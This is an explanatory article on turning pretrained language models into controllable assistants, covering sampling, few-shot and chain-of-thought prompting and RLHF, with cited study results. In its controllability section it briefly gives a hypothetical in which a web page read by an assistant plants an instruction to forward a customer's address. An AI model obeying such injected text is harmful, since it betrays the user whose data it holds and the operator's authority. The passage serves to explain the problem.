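# From Prompting to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: How a Language Model Is Turned into a Controllable Assistant

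## What a pretrained language model does with an instruction

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely every possible next piece is. Developers first fit the program to an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), uses "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained and "post-training" for all the later training that shapes it into an assistant. A base model continues the text it is given. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude trained base models further to make assistants that do what a person asks.

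### One token at a time

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. No list could hold every word, because people keep coining new ones. As Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents*, developers instead use an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which collects frequent chunks of text into a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Most entries are whole words, and roughly 30 to 40% are parts of words. Until recently, language models famously miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few chunks instead of ten letters. An instruction about spelling or character counts therefore depends on information that the model's input does not directly contain.

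In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of real text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model, to reduce this penalty, which does not depend on whether anyone found the text useful.

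To generate text, the same model runs in a loop. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, describe this as a walk down a branching tree. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything generated so far to assign a probability to every token and to a special end marker. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end marker. Each step depends on the whole history, so an early draw can determine the rest. If the first few tokens begin a new question, the rest will fit a text in which someone has just asked a new question.

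Users can adjust the draw. Behind the probabilities stand raw scores, one per token; the software raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. A setting called temperature divides the scores beforehand. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 the probabilities come out like this:

| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
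| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it across more tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. At temperature 1, tokens A and B together reach 0.910, so C is dropped and the probabilities of A and B scale up to 0.731 and 0.269. None of these settings changes the model's weights. If the most likely continuation of a request is another request, lowering the temperature only makes that continuation more likely.

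### Why a request can bring more requests

That outcome is common. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from OpenAI's early work in which the prompt asks the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and the model responds, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Fortune (2022) used the same request to show how hard it could be to get what one wanted from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, which might well respond with similar phrases.

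A base model continues a prompt as if it were the opening of a document, and most of the documents it was trained on came from the web. Web pages collected by the nonprofit Common Crawl make up 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, according to Barolo. On the web, a bare line about explaining the moon landing to a small child often appears in a worksheet or a list of essay topics, where the next line is another exercise, and sometimes on a question-and-answer page, where an answer follows. The model's output probabilities blend these cases, so it may produce either another exercise or an answer.

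Some invented numbers show the blending. Suppose the line comes from a list of exercises with probability 0.6 and from a question-and-answer page with probability 0.4. If an answer follows in 5% of such lists and on 90% of such pages, the chance of an answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39. If rewording the prompt raises the probability of a question-and-answer page to 0.9, the chance of an answer rises to about 0.82, although the model's weights and its knowledge of the moon landing are unchanged.

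OpenAI's researchers gave much the same diagnosis. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced the assistant model InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, drew the same contrast in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

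There is some evidence that the base model has the ability and merely fails to use it on request. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list was for in a short piece of code. The sample they print consists of four multiple-choice options, A to D, as if continuing an exam paper, but they add that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) accordingly describes the later training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do but was difficult to bring out with prompts, though one hand-picked question is weak evidence for such a general claim.

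Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) studied this more systematically in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They suspected that base models do worse on prompts that look unlike their pretraining text, so they trained one on tasks phrased as instructions. The resulting model, FLAN, improved on most kinds of task. But training on instructions helps little when the task is already to continue text. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly took the form of unfinished sentences.

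### Four ways of missing the point

Ouyang and colleagues show several of GPT-3's failures. They chose the prompts to illustrate certain behaviours but did not select among the outputs. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French. As in the moon-landing example, it repeated the request with variations.

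Another prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote a new question about socks and answered it, then wrote and answered another. The text reads like an interview and gives the person who asked no usable reply.

A base model may also add to the text it was given. In Jurafsky and Martin's second example, a model prompted with "Translate to French: The small dog" wrote that the small dog crossed the road instead of translating the phrase.

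Sometimes the model does answer, but incorrectly. GPT-3 stated that a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball would pull the ball in and make it bounce off, because pumpkins are strong magnets. This is a different kind of failure from the others. Rewording a prompt can get the model to give an answer instead of a list of exercises, but that answer can still be false.

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) measured how often a smaller model, GPT-2, followed instructions. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and it has 1.5 billion weights. The model was given the instructions that crowd workers had followed to build three well-known datasets, which were to write sentences about a photo caption, questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, or questions about the highlights of a news story. Human judges scored 500 outputs per task leniently, accepting a good beginning even if nonsense followed. GPT-2 succeeded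 in 0.4%, 0.2% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. On the much simpler instruction to write the nth word of a sentence, it succeeded in 2% of cases.

Efrat and Levy then sorted the errors in 150 outputs per task. In the caption task, 19% of outputs continued writing instructions. In the news task, 24% just added to the highlights, and 49% contained a type of question that the instructions explicitly forbade. GPT-2 also rarely produced the end marker, so even valid answers tended to continue into irrelevant text.

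Those rates come from a model that is tiny by present standards, so they can't be assumed to hold for current ones. But the cause remains. In 2025, Jurafsky and Martin still attributed such failures to training models only to predict the next word.

People who used GPT-3 seem to have adapted to this behavior. Ouyang and colleagues report that customers seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models, so OpenAI had to ask its hired labelers to write some when it began to train InstructGPT.

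### The steps from base model to assistant

Developers can change a language model's behaviour through its context (the text in front of the model) or its weights. Prompting changes only the context, by adding a written instruction, a few worked examples, or both. Chain-of-thought prompting also leaves the weights unchanged. It gets the model to write out intermediate reasoning, which becomes part of the context for the answer. A fixed prompt that sets up a helpful assistant can make a base model behave like one, and context distillation trains the weights to reproduce that behaviour without the prompt, using the model's own prompted outputs as training targets. Instruction fine-tuning trains the weights on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with the answers a developer wants. To build a reward model, developers ask people which of several answers they prefer and train a separate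 model whose scores predict those choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the assistant's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

Prompting, fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning run roughly from least to most computation. Prompting needs no training, though a long prompt takes up room in the context at every use. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second) and training the reinforcement learning model took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The two later stages thus took about 0.1% and 1.6% as much computation as pretraining. These are one company's figures from 2022, and they leave out the wages of some 40 contractors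 who wrote demonstrations and ranked answers.

The usual measure of how far a model has moved from its old version after a change to its weights is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Mu's lecture for Stanford's course CS224N, *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and RLHF*, introduces it as an expected log ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's, averaged over what the new model produces. In symbols, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the new model and q is the old one, called the reference.

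Take a base model that is evenly split between starting an answer and starting another request, (0.5, 0.5), and a trained model that starts an answer nine times in ten, (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of the trained model from the base model is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero. The order of the models matters, and putting the base model first gives 0.51 nats for the same pair. The divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so a shift of 0.37 nats at each of 100 tokens would total 37 nats. RLHF subtracts a multiple of this total from the reward. This KL penalty limits how far the model drifts in pursuit of a high score.

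### What it means to control a model

Controllability is how reliably a model behaves as the people who instruct or train it specify. It involves four tests, and a model can pass one and fail another.

The simplest kind of control is getting a model to follow explicit constraints. Anyone can check whether an output follows an instruction such as "Write your answer in two paragraphs or less." Ouyang and colleagues had labelers record whether outputs met such constraints, and one reason they call their trained models easier to control than GPT-3 is that those models did better on this measure. GPT-2 fails here, since half of its news outputs contained forbidden questions.

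Conflicting instructions are harder to handle. Suppose a company has told its assistant to discuss only the company's products, a customer asks for a poem, and a web page the assistant reads contains an instruction to forward the customer's address. A controllable model ranks these instructions by the authority of their sources. Pretraining does not teach a base model to do this, since all three are text in one document.

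The behaviour should also hold when a user insists, rephrases or looks for a way around it. It should survive further training too, since someone who adjusts the weights for a new purpose may accidentally undo what the model learned earlier.

Lastly, users should be able to steer the model away from the defaults that post-training leaves, such as excessive hedging. When asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, InstructGPT listed factors that make the outcome hard to predict, though the pumpkin would quite likely just explode. This habit does little harm if a user who wants a blunt one-line answer can get one by asking.

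The last two tests are in tension, since a model that changes course whenever it is asked to will also do so when it should not. A high score also does not mean that the model behaves well. When told to produce toxic text, InstructGPT produced text that was far more toxic than GPT-3's, which is successful control from the instruction-giver's point of view.

### The order of invention

Mu's 2023 lecture teaches prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF in order of the resources they require, using the drawbacks of each method to introduce the next. This order is good for learning but a poor guide to the history, because it suggests that researchers invented fine-tuning after running into the limits of prompting, and arrived at RLHF after running into the limits of fine-tuning.

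Learning from human comparisons predates both prompting GPT-3 with a few examples, which dates from 2020, and FLAN, from 2021. Christiano and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues extended it to language models in 2019, training them to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues combined demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, and acknowledged that their method followed Ziegler's and a later project on summaries. They applied it to a wide range of customer requests instead of a single task. Mu says the technique had not spread sooner partly because people commonly considered reinforcement learning on language models very hard to get right, and he adds that it still was.

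The course's teaching order has since changed too. Its 2026 lecture, Yang's *Post-training*, starts with instruction fine-tuning and spends the most time on direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

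## Prompting with instructions and worked examples

A base model continues whatever document its prompt appears to come from, so the easiest way to change its output is to change the prompt. A user can put an instruction before a query, which researchers call zero-shot prompting, or add some solved examples of the task, which they call few-shot prompting. The examples change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, an effect called in-context learning.

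### Building a prompt

Suppose the task is to sort news articles by topic. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, built their prompts for this task from an instruction, a template and k solved examples. The template puts each article after the word "Article" and its topic after the word "Category". The new article comes last, with its topic left blank. An invented prompt of this kind with no examples reads:

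```
Choose a topic for the news article: World, Sports, Business
or Science/Technology. Write only the topic.

Article: The central bank left its main interest rate at 3 percent.
Category:
```

With one example it becomes:

```
Choose a topic for the news article: World, Sports, Business
or Science/Technology. Write only the topic.

Article: The home side won the cup final on penalties.
Category: Sports

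Article: The central bank left its main interest rate at 3 percent.
Category:
```

And with three:

```
Choose a topic for the news article: World, Sports, Business
or Science/Technology. Write only the topic.

Article: The home side won the cup final on penalties.
Category: Sports

Article: Astronomers found water vapour around a distant planet.
Category: Science/Technology

Article: Two neighbouring states signed a border treaty.
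Category: World

Article: The central bank left its main interest rate at 3 percent.
Category:
```

The model assigns probabilities to the tokens that could follow the last colon, and the software samples from them as it does with any other text:

answer ~ p_θ(answer | instruction, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k), x)

The example articles are x₁ to x_k, their topics are y₁ to y_k, and x is the new article. The weights θ are the same for every k. If a task has a fixed list of answers, the software can choose the most probable answer on the list instead of sampling.

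Every example makes the prompt longer. If the instruction takes 20 tokens, the query 60 and each example 65, a prompt with eight examples has 20 + 60 + 8 × 65 = 600 tokens, compared with 80 for a prompt with no examples.

A program then has to turn the model's text into a usable answer, and this is easy to get wrong. Dwivedi and Soni's first script missed variants such as "Sci/Tech", and fixing it roughly tripled one model's measured score in the worst case.

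### What examples did for GPT-3

The paper that made this method popular is by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit. For each test question, they drew the examples at random from the task's training set. GPT-3's context window, the most text it can take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, which usually held 10 to 100 examples. These are some of its accuracies in percent:

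| Test | No examples | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (best ending for a story) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions nearly tripled, although its weights held the same facts in all three conditions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the expected style of answer, differed from GPT-3's pretraining text. This fits the diagnosis that a base model often has an ability but fails to use it on request.

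Examples can also show a model what form its answer should take. In the LAMBADA benchmark, the model must predict the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the sentence ends there, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue it. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, and including several solved exercises in the prompt led GPT-3 to answer with exactly one word. Including only one gave lower accuracy than including none. Several exercises improved GPT-3's accuracy but reduced that of the smallest model they trained by almost 20%, and on most tasks the benefit of examples grew with model size.

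### How many examples to give

Brown and colleagues found that more examples were usually, but not always, better. The pattern is much less regular in models that have been through post-training. Dwivedi and Soni had five such models sort the same 200 news articles into four topics, giving them zero to eight examples. They report an F1 score averaged over the topics, which depends on both how many of a topic's articles the model finds and how many others it wrongly includes. A perfect score is 1.

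| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

With 200 articles, a score near 0.9 has an uncertainty of about ±0.04, so the gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini may be due to chance. The losses for the two larger Llama models are too large to be explained by chance, but some of the loss may come from the form of the answers. Dwivedi and Soni cut every answer off after 20 tokens, so a model that started with an explanation could reach the limit before it named a topic. One small preprint on one dataset can't establish how many examples are best, but it gives reason to doubt the common advice to use three to five.

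Stronger models seem to need examples less. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested GPT-5 on pairs of research ideas. Adding three examples changed its accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at the lowest reasoning setting and from 61.1% to 60.4% at the highest. Examples can still help, though. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared three ways of prompting Claude Opus 4.6 and three sizes of GPT-5 on two classification datasets, and Opus with five examples did best on both. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

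Larger context windows let people put hundreds of examples in a prompt. Agarwal and colleagues were among the first to study these many-shot prompts, in 2024. That early work found results competitive with fine-tuning, according to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved log-linearly on nine of ten datasets, meaning that each doubling of the number of examples raised performance by about the same amount. GPT-4o improved less steadily.

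Later results are less encouraging. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 8 to 512 improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by about 1.8%, and o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512. A model that the researchers had trained further for many-shot learning gained over 15% across the same range. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested the method on translation into languages with little training text and found that the gains levelled off after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, though the context windows could hold a million.

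The effect of adding examples also depends on the kind of task. Chung and colleagues compared classification with mathematics, where each example included a worked solution. Adding examples steadily improved classification. In mathematics, it often hurt ordinary models, even the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, and mainly helped models trained to reason before answering. One of these, Qwen3-14B, scored 66.2% on geometry with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128.

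### Which examples, in what order and format

Chung and colleagues found that choosing examples similar to the query works for sorting bank customers' questions into categories, where similar questions tend to belong together. On mathematics, it did worse than choosing examples that were as dissimilar as possible, or using examples without any selection. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so the model may follow a solution that doesn't fit.

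*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that reordering the same examples caused large swings in accuracy, and that the best order for one model often failed on another. The swings shrink with hundreds of examples, at least in classification. Chung and colleagues also found this in classification when they tried five random orders, but with worked solutions, the scores varied more as they added examples. They suggest arranging the solutions so that each leads smoothly to the next. This raised scores by up to 5.4 points on one mathematics task.

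A prompt's formatting can change a model's accuracy even when the content stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, using a small grammar to generate prompts that differ only in capitals, spacing, separators and numbering. For example, "Passage" might become "PASSAGE", or a line break might replace a pair of vertical bars. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median difference was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The true spreads are probably wider, since ten formats are a small sample. Larger models, more examples and instruction fine-tuning did not remove the effect.

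Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates one example from the next. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the scores of three open models from 2024 varied by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". It averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the result with "?" was an outlier. Telling the model which separator to expect helped, and raised one model's score by 14 points.

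Research from 2026 suggests that some of this sensitivity concerns the form of the answer more than its content. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks, using five ways of requesting the output. The models differed sharply in how much the wording of the request mattered, and the differences in accuracy largely followed how often a program could read the answer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which format affected the better model less, but still affected it, and no format was best in every case.

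### Correct, random and reversed labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that correct labels in the examples made little difference to performance. They gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, 16 examples for each of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points and generally stayed well above that of a prompt with no examples.

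They then replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences from elsewhere, and several models lost 3 to 16 points. When they instead replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict the label from the input lost 5 to 16 points. So the examples mostly showed what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out. In the news prompt above, the model could infer that one of a few topic names comes next even if the topic after each article were wrong.

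Random labels are a weak test of whether a model learns from labels, however, because they contain no consistent rule to learn. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, so that every positive film review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They scored the model's answers against the correct labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below the 50% expected from guessing, while one that relies on the usual meaning of the labels should stay above it.

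Text-davinci-002, a model in the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. Small models barely changed, and the original GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance. This helps reconcile the two studies, since Min and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-3. But labels can affect smaller models too. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels.

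Jerry Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM, a Google base model, with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction fine-tuning. With reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored meaningfully below chance. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest model size. Instruction fine-tuning made the model better at picking up a new convention but less likely to adopt one that contradicts ordinary English. In a prompt, inventing a word may therefore work better than redefining a familiar one.

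### How the examples could work

One account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In this account, the model saw many tasks during pretraining and uses the examples in the prompt as evidence to infer which one the current document contains. A request about the moon landing is ambiguous in a similar way, since it could come from a worksheet or a question-and-answer page.

Suppose a model classifying film reviews starts with odds of 99 to 1 that "positive" and "negative" have their usual meaning rather than the reverse, and that under either reading, each example's label fits with probability 0.9. Each reversed example then divides the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds fall to 11 to 1 after one reversed example, about 1.2 to 1 after two, and 0.14 to 1 after three, which gives the reversed meaning a probability of 88%. Equal numbers of correct and reversed examples cancel out and leave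 the odds at 99 to 1, which is roughly why random labels do little harm.

The Bayesian account fits these results only roughly. Sixteen random labels include ten or more wrong ones in about 23% of prompts, which would be enough to make this simple learner reverse its answers. The accuracy losses Min and colleagues report are too small for that, so the account needs at least one more hypothesis, such as that the labels mean nothing. It also has trouble explaining the effect of model size. Jerry Wei and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have stronger expectations about ordinary words, which should make them less likely to follow reversed labels, but they found the opposite. One could argue that larger models use the evidence more accurately, but then the account would fit either result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) models next-token probabilities as Bayesian updating and finds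 the adaptation to reversed labels consistent with that model, which is fairly weak evidence for it.

A second account is based on attention heads, the components that let the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copy what came after it. This copying would explain why format matters so much, and why a prompt full of topic names yields a topic name.

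Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, devised a test in which copying gives the wrong answer. Each prompt presents an invented language. In one example, "big" adds the ending *-or* to a noun, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt shows three of the four combinations of size and number, including *zud-or-um* for one big zud, then asks for the missing combination with a new noun, "many big wugs". The rules give *wug-or-nak*, whereas copying the endings from the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. The endings and nouns change with every prompt, so the model can't have memorised them.

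Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia-12B, a 2023 model with 12 billion weights, gave the copied answer 80% of the two answers' combined probability, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9%. When the models had to write the word themselves, those that copied produced the correct form in at most 5% of prompts, and those that combined the rules did so in 30% to 93%.

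Yang and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to a few words at a time to find which part of the prompt was responsible. In Pythia-2.8B, the copied answer was about eight times as likely as the correct one, but blocking the misleading ending made the correct answer about 13 times as likely as the copied one. In Qwen3-8B, the correct answer was much more likely until they blocked the word "many" or its equivalent in the question, which made the copied answer more likely.

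Copying is therefore a real mechanism, but it can't fully explain how newer models behave. Suppressing it is also not enough to make a model write the correct form. One small model still couldn't do so after training suppressed its attention to the misleading ending. In another, the rate of correct forms rose from near zero to near 100% after further training on text that was 3% invented dictionaries with questions. During the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model, the question word began to influence the answer more than the nearby example did between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy among four choices passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the missing form with any regularity at about 3.6 trillion. The test uses a single artificial task and models of at most 13 billion weights, so how much frontier models still copy is unknown.

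The third account is that the model runs something like a training algorithm while it reads. Earlier theoretical work showed that attention layers can carry out a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training, on the examples in the prompt. The result of the step lives in the model's temporary internal state and the weights don't change. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend this to prompts that list earlier attempts at a task with a score for each. Policy gradient methods are the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that make an output more likely in proportion to its reward. For N attempts with internal representations y_i and scores r_i, Kaneko and Baldwin construct an attention layer that updates the model's state h as follows:

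h_new = h + (η/N) Σ r_i y_i

Here η sets the step size. If three attempts score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, subtracting the average leaves +0.4, 0 and −0.4. The state then moves towards the first attempt and away from the third, which makes outputs like the first more likely.

Their proof shows that such a layer can exist in a simplified one-layer model, and they don't claim that real models contain it. Their experiments give the idea some support. Across five open models, the higher an attempt's score in the prompt, the more its probability rose, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.74 on reading comprehension and arithmetic. Shuffling the scores among the attempts reduced the correlation to about zero, so the models were responding to the scores. But a model that had only learned to imitate text that follows a good score would produce the same result. The experiments also differ from ordinary prompting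 with worked examples, which carry no scores.

These accounts may be compatible, since an attention head that copies could be part of a system whose outputs resemble Bayesian inference. Copying has the most direct evidence of the three because Yang and colleagues intervened on it inside trained models.

### What a prompt cannot do

A prompt affects the model only while it is in the context, so making the behaviour permanent requires changing the weights. A service that answers a million queries with the 600-token prompt described earlier sends the same eight examples a million times, a total of 520 million tokens. Software can store and reuse the computation for a shared opening, as *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* does, but the examples still take up room in the context window.

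The window also limits how much a user can teach the model. GPT-3's window held at most 100 examples. Current windows are hundreds of times longer, but long examples fill them quickly. Chung and colleagues found that a worked geometry solution can be about 30 times as long as an example from the bank task, so at most a few hundred fit. The translation results also suggest that a model may stop benefiting from additional examples well before the window is full.

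The dependence on wording is harder to plan around. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of the problem, cites a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst phrasing of a prompt and 45 percentage points higher with the best. Another study, with 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which model performed best. A developer can search for a good prompt by testing several on queries with known answers. But Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model only weakly predicts its performance on another, so a developer who switches models has to repeat the search.

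## Asking the model to reason step by step

The examples in a few-shot prompt can include the reasoning that leads to each answer. A large enough model then writes out its own reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and it is right far more often on problems with several steps.

### One problem, three prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. An ordinary few-shot prompt, in shortened wording, looks like this:

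```
Problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls. He buys 2 cans of 3 balls.
How many does he have?
Solution: The answer is 11.

Problem: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6.
How many does it have?
Solution:
```

In their illustration the model answers 27. The chain-of-thought prompt changes only the solved example:

```
Problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls. He buys 2 cans of 3 balls.
How many does he have?
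Solution: Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6.
5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.
```

Problem: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6.
How many does it have?
Solution:
```

The model now writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the solved example and wrote the first words of the solution themselves:

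```
Problem: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6.
How many does it have?
Solution: Let's think step by step.
```

In a document, a sentence like "Let's think step by step" usually comes before written-out reasoning, so the model continues the prompt with reasoning of its own, perhaps "After lunch 3 apples are left, and 6 more make 9." The software then appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", runs the model again on the whole text, and takes the first number the model writes as the answer.

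### What the two prompts achieved

Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples with reasoning by hand and used the same eight for all their free-response maths tests. Their hardest test was GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Weights | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (instruction-trained) | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
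| GPT-3 (instruction-trained) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense, and they scored slightly worse with the chains than without them. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The middle-sized PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for chains to help at roughly 100 billion weights, although they had already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion.

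That threshold has since dropped considerably. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, attributes this partly to developers fine-tuning models to write chains of thought. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 7 billion weights, scored 88.6% on GSM8K when the prompt contained only the problem.

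The benefit also depends on how many steps a problem requires. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without reasoning in the examples. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, reasoning raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Kojima and colleagues mostly used text-davinci-002, the same 175-billion-weight model as in the table above:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
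|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding one general sentence to the prompt worked much better than including eight solved problems without their reasoning steps, but not quite as well as including eight with them. The wording of the sentence mattered. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% accuracy on MultiArith, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly less than adding no sentence.

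Results also depend on how the reasoning in the examples is worded. Reasoning chains written by three people each at least doubled the GSM8K score of LaMDA, another Google model. But when Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

Some of the measured gains come from the form of the answer rather than the reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, "Let's think step by step" appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But Kojima and colleagues got 54.3% without reasoning by changing only the phrase that asks for the answer. On GSM8K, the gain remained after the same change, with accuracy of 12.5% without reasoning and 40.5% with it.

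### Taking a vote

A single chain can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore sampled 40 chains for each problem, at a temperature of 0.7 for PaLM, and took the most common final answer:

answer = argmax_a Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

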